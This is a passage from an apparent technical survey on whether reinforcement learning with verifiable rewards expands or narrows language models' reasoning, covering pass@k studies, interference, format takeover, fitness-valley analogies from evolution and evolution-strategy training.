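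Failure on every attempt is harder to interpret. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A softmax policy gives every possible text some probability, so no answer is impossible, and the practical question is how many attempts are reasonable. Pass@k also checks only the final answer. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

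### Base models that overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B before and after GRPO training on six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school problems to AIME. They drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k=128$. The pattern was the same on programming and visual reasoning tasks.

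The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests that way. For AIME, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves looked similar. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems, and the trained model for four.

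Their own training runs give a more mixed picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, all six trained models beat the base model at $k=256$, though by six problems at most. On a separate set of 821 harder problems, three of the six were slightly ahead. The base model's advantage became clear only when GRPO training continued:

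| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These runs used only 2,000 training problems. Between updates 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems in the table, so some of the narrowing may come from overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain all of it, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

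Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR. They contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$. The network could therefore represent a wider range of solutions than it produced after reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of training first produced those solutions.

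A model can lose rare solutions even when the reward landscape has no valley. Training maximises average reward, which is pass@1. If the success rate on one problem among thousands drops from 1% to 0.01%, the average hardly changes, so the objective barely penalises the drop. The reward gradient for that problem is then much smaller than before, and further training may not recover the lost solutions.

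### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, proposed a reason for these losses in October 2025. Suppose that training makes one update on an answer $y$ to problem $x$, with advantage $A$ and step size $\eta$. The log-probability of an answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

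Reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions and less likely if they point in opposite directions. The paper calls the second case *negative interference*.

The researchers trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and tracked correct answers that the base models had written. These answers became less and less likely during training, while average accuracy kept rising. After about 300 updates, average pass@256 across four benchmarks had fallen below the base model's. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference between them had larger drops in pass@128. This is a correlation, but the formula provides a plausible explanation for it.

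Most successful samples come from problems that the model already solves often, so these problems determine most of the updates. When the updates interfere with problems the model rarely solves, those problems produce even fewer successes and have even less influence on later updates. Nguyen and colleagues call this *winner-take-all*, a term they take from Schaul and colleagues' work on plateaus. They also describe some correct answers as lying in a "valley", by which they mean a region of low probability under the model. Their measurements don't show a valley in the return landscape.

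A remedy called SELF trains only on problems where the model's single most likely answer is wrong. It also changes the penalty for drifting from the base model. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so it barely penalizes the model for no longer giving an answer. SELF averages over the base model's answers, so it penalizes the model heavily for dropping them. Across three models and four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO beat the base model at large $k$ in 2 of 12 comparisons, and SELF did so in 9, with similar accuracy at $k=1$. Because SELF makes both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributes, but the narrowing is evidently avoidable in reinforcement learning.

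### Longer training

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early reply to Yue and colleagues. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that most studies stopped after a few hundred updates, before new strategies had time to develop. Their method, ProRL, trains for much longer and periodically resets both the optimiser and the reference model that the policy must stay close to. They reported that it reached new kinds of solution. Pass@256 kept falling during the longer runs of both Yue and Nguyen, so the number of updates alone can't explain this result, and the resets may matter more.

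Yao and colleagues tried in October 2025 to reconcile the two positions with a two-stage theory. Suppose a model has a common answer with a decent reward, a common answer with no reward, and a rare answer with the highest reward. Training first shifts probability from the unrewarded answer to the decent one, while the rare answer's probability stays about the same or falls. Once the decent answer dominates, the average reward is close to the reward for that answer. The rare answer then has a positive advantage whenever the model samples it, and the decent one has a negative advantage, so probability moves to the rare answer. According to this account, training narrows a model's abilities at first but can widen them if it continues long enough.

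The second stage may take too long to matter. In the earlier example of coverage collapse, the best answer recovered only after becoming far too rare for a real run to sample. The theory also requires some correct answers to earn more than others, but a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score. Under such a reward, two correct answers both become more likely while the model still makes mistakes, but the more common one gains probability faster. When nearly every answer is correct, little gradient is left to bring the rare one back. Yao and colleagues reply that GRPO's correction for the difference between the old and new policies distinguishes among correct answers, but the distinctions needn't favour better reasoning.

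Their experiments test a remedy, not the two stages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that uses only the updates from worse-than-average answers. These updates make failures less likely without directly reinforcing any success. On AIME 2025, the model trained this way solved 20 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and ordinary GRPO each solved 14. On AIME 2024, both versions of GRPO solved 22 and the base model 20. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' AIME 2024 result, ordinary GRPO didn't fall behind its base model at $k=256$ on either competition. It did fall behind on a multiple-choice benchmark, where the base model reached 100%, but guessing could produce that score with 256 attempts.

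### How much of the gain is formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the changes inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and all later checkpoints so that each feature would mean the same thing in all of them.

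In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO substantially changed only about ten features. Those that became stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, formula delimiters and breaks between reasoning steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity, without any training, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A further 2,000 updates did improve the reasoning, however, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

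Du and colleagues also looked at 29 school-level word problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts, so on these problems training had made solutions it could already produce more likely.

The 29 problems were easy, though, because the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average. A problem was selected only because one particular answer to it was wrong, so the result is little evidence about problems that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts. Even with 29 successes out of 29, the base model could still be unable to solve up to about 10% of problems selected this way. In the *Manufactoria* tasks of the previous section, by contrast, training succeeded from a success rate much closer to zero.

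### Better steps and longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) that making existing skills more reliable can produce abilities that look new. If a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem $0.3^5\approx0.24\%$ of the time. If training raises each step's success rate to 70%, the model solves the problem $0.7^5\approx17\%$ of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

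They tested this with invented algebra, such as adding the settings of a three-rotor cipher machine. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed on all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on that 22.6%. Across test problems, the product of the success rates on single steps correlated strongly (between 0.69 and 0.96) with success on the whole problem.

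The training enabled the models to solve long problems, although it never rewarded them for solving one. It thus got them across a plateau by improving parameters that short and long problems share, as training on easier graph puzzles did in Prakash and Buvanesh's work. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the test counted an answer as correct only if it was marked as final and matched exactly. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations that they had previously mastered, but the Qwen models mostly did not.

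The five-step example also fits the position of Yue and colleagues. A base model with a success rate of 0.24% would probably fail 128 times in a row, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Whether training created the ability or amplified it therefore depends on the number of attempts. The distinction matters in practice when solutions are longer. Over 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 30% to 95% raises the success rate from about 3 in 100 billion to 36%. No realistic amount of sampling would have found such a solution in the base model, even though the model could complete each step 30% of the time.

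This argument assumes that a model that can do the steps can also chain them together, which is not always true. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, June 2026) tested this with chains of short arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the supervised data included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when the data contained only the separate problems. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, however, models that knew two functions $f$ and $g$ did learn to compute $f(g(x))$ through reinforcement learning.

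*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026), the newest of these studies, offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes measuring, before training, how often the base model produces a complete correct solution and how reliably it performs each step when someone else sets the steps up. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model has to learn to combine the steps. If the steps are unreliable too, the model needs other training first.

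In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, enough to produce some complete solutions, reinforcement learning led to large gains. Wang's models avoided this problem because they earned rewards on single operations and could apparently already apply several in a row.

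The second and third of Qu's cases are plateaus in the reward landscape, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model would have to lose reward before improving. The cases are not sharply separate, because their boundaries depend on the number of attempts and because it is hard to list the steps of a real mathematics problem, which may have several solutions.

In 2026, AI systems settled several open problems in mathematics. These results rule out a low limit on what the whole process of building such systems can achieve, but they don't show which part supplied the ability. Pretraining, supervised examples, reinforcement learning and extensive search at the time of use could all have contributed. Search matters especially in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out one correct attempt among thousands of failures. A system with such a checker benefits from high pass@k even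 if its pass@1 is low.

### When one format takes over

Researchers studying public models can't easily tell what a model owes to its earlier training, because developers rarely publish the training data. In *Echo Chamber* (April 2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, most with 150 million parameters, on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included sets of solved mathematics problems with recognisable formats. In TinyGSM, every solution is a Python function with a fixed name. OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell from the format of a model's answers which source it was imitating, before and during reinforcement learning on school-level word problems.

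One experiment provides the clearest controlled case of path dependence in RLVR. It used the same reward, algorithm and questions for two models that had earlier trained on different amounts of OpenMathInstruct1. The first model had trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the reinforcement learning data, it had switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format. The second model had trained on TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1. It started with similar shares of the two formats but moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 format instead.

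In the second model, TinyGSM answers were more accurate than the others at the start of reinforcement learning, but the others replaced them. The model ended up less accurate than the first model, and its accuracy fell again near the end of training. The same reversal occurred with both PPO and GRPO, so it is less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

A simple model suggests how the less accurate format can win. Suppose that one format has a share $x$ of the answers and accuracy $a$, while the other has the remaining share and accuracy $b$. The expected return and its slopes are

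$$J=xa+(1-x)b,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=a-b,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=x,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial b}=1-x.$$

Training shifts answers towards the format that is currently more accurate, but it also gives the model more practice with the more common format. A common format can therefore improve fast enough to overtake one that was initially more accurate, which the model then practises less and less. The trap with $q$ and $c$ from the section on early commitment has the same structure, and it can occur without a valley. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data may have made that format easier to improve without much changing how often the model used it.

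In most runs, the small models settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, but models with one billion parameters behaved differently. On a mixture of all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM, while the larger one settled on ordinary language, even though that format was the least common at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. The larger model still ended up more accurate than the small one, so a format that starts out less accurate can be a good choice if the model can improve more with it.

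Two variations weakened the takeover. When the penalty for drifting from the base model was ten times stronger, PPO kept some answers in ordinary language and reached a similar final accuracy, although GRPO still converged on one format. Expert iteration, which uses the model's correct answers for supervised training, shifted the formats only slightly, but the models ended up less accurate than with PPO. Each round of supervised training restarted from the base model, so a small preference had less chance to compound.

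Nguyen and colleagues later saw a similar takeover in Qwen2.5-Math, a public model that can reason in program code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, which supplied the reward, and the model gradually stopped using code during reinforcement learning. It also stopped using code on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate, and its performance there fell.

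### Different methods for different problems

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead a model to a single method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a number system whose 11 elements had unfamiliar names. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In others, it had to find the starting number from the operations and the result. The first kind is easiest to solve forwards, by applying the operations in order, and the second is easiest to solve backwards, by undoing them.

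The researchers trained three versions of the model on supervised examples that worked forwards, backwards, or in a random mixture of the two. They then used GRPO on longer problems with six to nine operations.

| Methods in the supervised examples | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

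The model with both methods learned to choose the right one for each kind of problem, mostly within about 40 updates. After that, it kept getting better at carrying out the methods, but more slowly. Neither of the other two models learned the method it lacked. The backwards-only model reached 96% on the problems that suit its method and stayed at about 12% on the others.

When 90% of the training problems suited the forward method, the model came to use it in about 90% of its answers, and accuracy was still nearly perfect. A method can thus become dominant because it suits most of the problems. Someone who counted only how often each method appears could mistake this for the takeover that Zhao and colleagues observed.

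The outcomes probably differed because of the reward. In the arithmetic task, the wrong method succeeded only about one time in ten, so the model could get much more reward by telling the problems apart. The word problems in *Echo Chamber* were all of one general type, and any of the formats could solve them, so a model could use one format for everything and lose little reward.

### Base model, data order and random seed

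There is strong evidence that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the base model. *Echo Chamber* and *Select and Improve* changed only the earlier training data and got different outcomes from the same kind of reinforcement learning. Qu also describes 2026 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on models taken from the middle of pretraining improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$, whereas reinforcement learning after a supervised phase mainly concentrated the model on fewer solutions. Most of the controlled experiments use small models and narrow tasks, so the size of these effects in the largest models is uncertain.

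Evidence about the order of the training data is more indirect. The curriculum studies in the previous section mostly changed which problems a model saw as well as when it saw them. The *Manufactoria* experiments come closer to a test of order, because neither partial credit nor the all-or-nothing reward was enough on its own, and using them in the reverse order would presumably have failed too. Interference is another reason to expect order to matter, because mastering some problems early can make successes on others too rare to learn from later. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on the same problems in different orders.

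Evidence on the effect of random seeds comes from small numbers of runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the supervised phase with three seeds and ran GRPO once from each resulting model. All three runs that started with both methods reached at least 95% accuracy, so the choice of method did not seem to depend on luck in that experiment.

The set of hard problems a model learns appears to vary more between runs. When Chen, He and Zhao trained each of their models three times, between 9% and 22% of the hard problems were learned in some runs but not others, although some of these may have had success rates close to 10%, the threshold for counting as learned. Chance could also have larger effects, because the committal behaviour described earlier can lock a policy into whatever it happens to sample first. Three runs are too few to rule this out. If one run in five ended with a different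 method, three runs would include no example of it about half the time.

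## Comparisons with evolution and with evolutionary search

A policy gradient run trains a single policy, and each update makes worse behaviour rarer. A population of organisms always includes some less fit individuals, and these can carry the population across a fitness valley. Some researchers train neural networks with evolutionary methods, and a few have compared the results with GRPO's.

### How populations cross valleys

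Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long a crossing takes. In asexual organisms, two mutations can combine only if both occur in the same line of descent. In the simplest case, $N$ individuals start with a fitness of 1. A first mutation lowers fitness to $1-\delta$ and a second raises it to $1+s$. Each mutation occurs with probability $\mu$ per individual per generation.

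In a small population, the harmful first mutation can spread to every individual by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. The chance that one mutant's descendants take over is

$$\rho=\frac{e^{\delta}-1}{e^{N\delta}-1},$$

which falls almost exponentially as $N$ grows. Once they have taken over, the second mutation is an ordinary improvement on the new normal form.

In a large population, the harmful mutation almost never takes over, but its carriers may leave some descendants before they die out, and one of these may acquire the second mutation. This is *stochastic tunnelling*. A lucky lineage of harmful mutants grows to about $1/\delta$ individuals and lasts about $1/\delta$ generations, which gives the second mutation about $1/\delta^2$ chances to occur. Only a fraction $\delta$ of lineages get this far, and a new beneficial mutant escapes early extinction with a probability of about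 $s$. A given first mutant therefore leads to a crossing with probability

$$p\approx\delta\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^2}\cdot\mu s=\frac{\mu s}{\delta}.$$

Since $N\mu$ first mutants appear per generation, the average wait is about $\delta/(N\mu^2s)$ generations if $\delta$ is much larger than $2\sqrt{\mu s}$. Below that, the first mutation is effectively neutral.

With the fitnesses of the two-gene example, $\delta=0.05$ and $s=0.10$, and a mutation rate of $\mu=10^{-5}$, the formulas give these waits:

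| Population size | Usual way across | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Drift | 450,000 |
| 100 | Drift | 2.9 million |
| 10,000 | Tunnelling | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Tunnelling | 5,000 |

The mechanism switches at about 157 individuals, and around that size the wait exceeds ten million generations. If either mutation can come first, all the waits are about half as long. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* similarly finds that when an immediate improvement is also available, medium-sized populations are the most likely to take it, while smaller and larger ones more often cross the valley.

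Each extra step reduces the chance of crossing far more in a valley than on a plateau. With the same numbers, each additional harmful step divides the chance that a first mutant succeeds by $\delta/\mu=5{,}000$. If the intermediate forms are neutral, going from two mutations to three divides it by only ten, provided the population is much larger than 10,000.

### An experiment without harmful mutations

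Biologists can rarely follow every harmful mutation in a living population, but they can do so with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Covert, Lenski and colleagues used such programs in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013). In some populations, they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one, and these populations ended up with lower fitness than the unrestricted ones.

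The researchers then traced the ancestry of the most successful program in each of 50 unrestricted populations and undid the harmful mutations one at a time. According to a blog post by Covert, 45,000 generations had produced only 36 harmful mutations that later made a large gain possible. Only 11 were necessary for further progress; without them, evolution stalled, possibly for a very long time. Valley crossings were rare but had a large effect on final fitness.

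### The nearest counterparts in reinforcement learning

Genetic drift resembles the sampling noise in policy updates. An agent that learns from few episodes can by chance reinforce a worse action and then discover which actions should follow it. The same noise can also lock the policy into the worse action, as in the experiments of Chung and colleagues.

The nearest counterpart of tunnelling is a behaviour that a policy keeps at low probability while it does not yet increase reward. In the population of one million, new mutations replace the harmful mutants that die out, so about 200 individuals, or 0.02%, carry the first mutation at any time. Nothing in a plain policy gradient stops the probability of a rare action from falling further. In the earlier trap, where a first 1 increases expected reward only if another 1 usually follows, the probability of the first 1 fell to about $2\times10^{-21}$.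 If something had held it at 0.02%, the policy would have escaped after about half a million updates instead of more than $10^{21}$. An entropy bonus acts roughly like mutation, because it pushes the probability of rare actions back up.

Parallel training runs resemble a population divided into isolated groups. Bitbol and Schwab's *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2014) showed that dividing a population speeds up a crossing significantly only if each group is small enough to cross by drift. In the example above, a single population of 10,000 needs about 500,000 generations. If the same individuals live in 200 isolated groups of 50, the fastest group crosses after roughly 8,000 generations, ignoring reverse mutations. Many training runs are useful only if chance can lead them to different solutions. Runs that follow nearly exact gradients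 from the same starting policy will all end at the same solution.

Changing the training tasks in reinforcement learning is similar to changing the environment in evolution. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* studied digital organisms in environments that change in cycles. A valley under one reward may be a slope under another, so changing the reward can free a stuck policy. The switch from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward in the *Manufactoria* experiments may have worked this way, although the obstacle there may have been a plateau rather than a valley.

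Random actions also have a biological counterpart in the variation among individuals with the same genes. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) finds that this variation speeds up valley crossing. A genotype's fitness is an average over the outcomes it can produce, much as a random policy's return is an average over the actions it can take.

### Where the analogy fails

An asexual organism has one genome, and its mutations disappear if its descendants die out, whereas a policy contains many behaviours at once. If the policy learns what to do after a rare action, that knowledge stays in its parameters even as the action becomes rarer, unless other updates overwrite it. Later, a small rise in the action's probability can be enough to make the action worthwhile. But because the behaviours share parameters, improving one can damage another, which doesn't happen between separate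 organisms.

A population without any AB individuals usually has to produce Ab or aB first. A language model policy can skip the intermediate form and move probability straight to the complete solution if that solution is common enough to appear in its samples.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useful mutation in an otherwise poor genome is likely to be lost. Reinforcement learning methods that assign credit to each action separately can reinforce a good step in a bad episode. GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, is closer to natural selection in this respect.

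Designers can also change the landscape on purpose by rewarding partial solutions, adding easier problems, or starting episodes halfway through a task. Evolution can build on simpler intermediate forms only if they happen to be useful to the organism.

### Evolution strategies

An *evolution strategy* is a search method that keeps one set of parameters $\theta$ and, at each step, makes $N$ copies with different random perturbations $\sigma\varepsilon_i$. It runs every copy, rescales the returns to scores $Z_i$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and updates the parameters by

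$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The parameters move towards the perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The method needs only the returns, not the gradient of the network.

This looks like a crude way to estimate the slope of the return $R(\theta)$. But Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that the method climbs a different function,

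$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

which is the average return of the perturbed copies. Random actions smooth the return in a similar way, but here the noise is in the parameters.

Lehman and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with gradient ascent on landscapes with two parameters. In one, a strip of zero reward separated the starting point from higher ground. With $\sigma=0.18$, some copies landed beyond the strip and scored well, which moved the parameters across. Gradient ascent stopped at the edge unless it had enough momentum, which makes a learner continue in its recent direction. But momentum also carried it over the edge in a control landscape with nothing on the far side, while the evolution strategy stayed where it was.

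In another landscape, a series of small peaks led towards the best region. With $\sigma=0.16$, the evolution strategy passed the peaks without getting stuck. With $\sigma=0.048$, it moved from one to the next and got stuck on the last, and with $\sigma=0.002$, it got stuck on the first. Large perturbations can also do harm. On a rising path that steadily narrowed, gradient ascent reached the end, while an evolution strategy with $\sigma=0.12$ stopped early because too many of its copies fell off the sides. On a ring-shaped peak with a hole in the middle, the strategy with $\sigma=0.16$ settled in the hole, where the average return of its copies was highest, although the unperturbed parameters received zero return.

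These examples show that an evolution strategy can cross a valley that stops gradient ascent on the unsmoothed return, but not that it can cross one that stops a policy gradient method, whose random actions also smooth the return. Either kind of noise, in the parameters or in the actions, might remove a valley that the other leaves in place.

An evolution strategy cannot tunnel through a valley as a biological population does, because it merges all copies into one set of parameters after every step, so no worse copy survives to be perturbed again. To cross the valley, some copies have to reach the far side in a single perturbation. A *genetic algorithm* is closer to a biological population because it keeps separate individuals between generations. But the one that Lehman and colleagues tested kept only the best 5% of each generation, which would remove most harmful intermediates.

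They also trained simulated humanoid robots to similar performance with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, and then perturbed the policies' parameters. The policies from the evolution strategy retained significantly more of their performance than the others. A similar effect occurs in digital organisms, where at high mutation rates slower replicators that tolerate mutations can outcompete faster ones that don't. An evolution strategy therefore moves towards broad peaks and away from the fragile policies that Rahn and colleagues found, whose performance can collapse after a small change in parameters.

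### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all the parameters of language models, using only 30 perturbed copies per update. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can be combined as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 to reach 950. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For GRPO, it shows the better result from two group sizes.

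| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed PPO and GRPO on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for all of the evolution strategy's runs. The difference is clearest for the smallest model. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 30 answers has a 3% chance of containing a correct one, so GRPO receives little signal. The low signal reflects a plateau, and the comparison gives no evidence of a valley.

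The two methods also get variety from different sources. GRPO samples different answers from the same model, while the evolution strategy adds noise to the model's parameters and has each perturbed copy always pick its most probable next token. Parameter noise can change the model's approach to many puzzles at once, which may make a useful behavior easier to detect, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

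In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a much smaller difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks, with 200 training examples each, and measured accuracy in percent:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 updates | Evolution strategy, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
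| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The two methods changed the weights very differently, however. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far from the base model as GRPO did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. About 88% of the weight changes under GRPO were close to zero, compared with 2% to 4% under the evolution strategy.

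They explain the difference as a random walk. If a direction in parameter space has no effect on the reward, the scores $Z_i$ contain no information about it, and each update adds random movement. With $d$ such directions, the distance after $T$ updates is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}.$$

For four billion parameters, 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075, random drift alone would produce a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all of the movement was random drift that contributed little to the trained task.

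This drift may still affect other abilities. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 percentage points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. The score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions. Accuracy did not drop significantly at any of the three intermediate points, and some intermediate models did better than both endpoints. Three points could miss a narrow dip, and the result covers only these tasks, but it is direct evidence that no wide valley separates the evolution strategy's solution from GRPO's. The methods can take very different routes through a largely flat landscape and still reach the same region of good solutions.

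### A theorem about two peaks

*HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with a population of solutions to scientific and engineering problems. A language model receives an earlier solution, usually a program, and proposes a change. GRPO trains the model on the resulting scores, while a selection rule keeps solutions that score well or differ from the others. The paper includes a theorem intended to explain why GRPO alone gets stuck.

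The theorem represents each solution as a point $v$ in a space where similar solutions lie close together. The reward has a lower peak at $v_{\text{loc}}$ and a higher one at $v_{\text{opt}}$, both of width $w$ and separated by a distance $L$:

$$r(v)=A_{\text{loc}}\,e^{-\lVert v-v_{\text{loc}}\rVert^2/2w^2}+A_{\text{opt}}\,e^{-\lVert v-v_{\text{opt}}\rVert^2/2w^2}.$$

GRPO always begins from the same solution and moves one point uphill. Suppose that $L>2w$, that the lower peak is not too low, and that the start lies less than a fraction

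$$\gamma\approx\frac12-\frac{w^2}{L^2}\ln\frac{A_{\text{opt}}}{A_{\text{loc}}}$$

of the way from the lower peak to the higher one. GRPO then converges to the lower peak. In the proof, the point first approaches the line through the two peaks, where the slope changes sign at $\gamma$. If the peaks are six widths apart and one is twice as high as the other, $\gamma$ is about 0.48, so GRPO climbs the lower peak from almost any start that is closer to it.

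Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. The theorem assumes that a valley separates the peaks and that the learner is on the wrong side of it, so any method that only climbs will fail. It doesn't show that real problems have such a landscape.

The theorem also leaves out the smoothing that comes from sampling. In the paper's model, GRPO's answers are normally distributed around the current point, but the theorem uses the slope of $r$ at that point instead of the slope of the average reward. If the answers have a standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, averaging widens both peaks to $\sqrt{w^2+\tau^2}$. In the example, the lower peak disappears once $\tau$ exceeds about $2.1w$, leaving a single peak about $0.1w$ from the original higher one. Climbing the average reward would then lead from the lower peak to the higher, so the theorem applies only if the answers are narrowly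 spread.

A wide spread also flattens narrow peaks, in this case by a factor of about 2.3 for each dimension in which they are narrow. With 100 such dimensions, almost no reward would be left to measure. Evolution strategies have the same difficulty, so their success with 30 copies suggests that the language-model tasks above depend on far fewer directions than there are parameters.

A single normal distribution also cannot represent a language model that splits its probability between very different answers. If such a model occasionally produces an answer near the higher peak, training can reinforce that answer without the model having to pass through the region between the peaks.

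Su and colleagues contrast GRPO with a model of HELIX that follows the same slope but adds random noise at every step. In the long run, the density of its solutions is proportional to $e^{2\eta r/\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ the step size and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, so they concentrate around the higher peak. The noise allows them to leave the lower peak. This part of the theory applies no selection to HELIX's population, and GRPO with the same noise would have the same long-run distribution.

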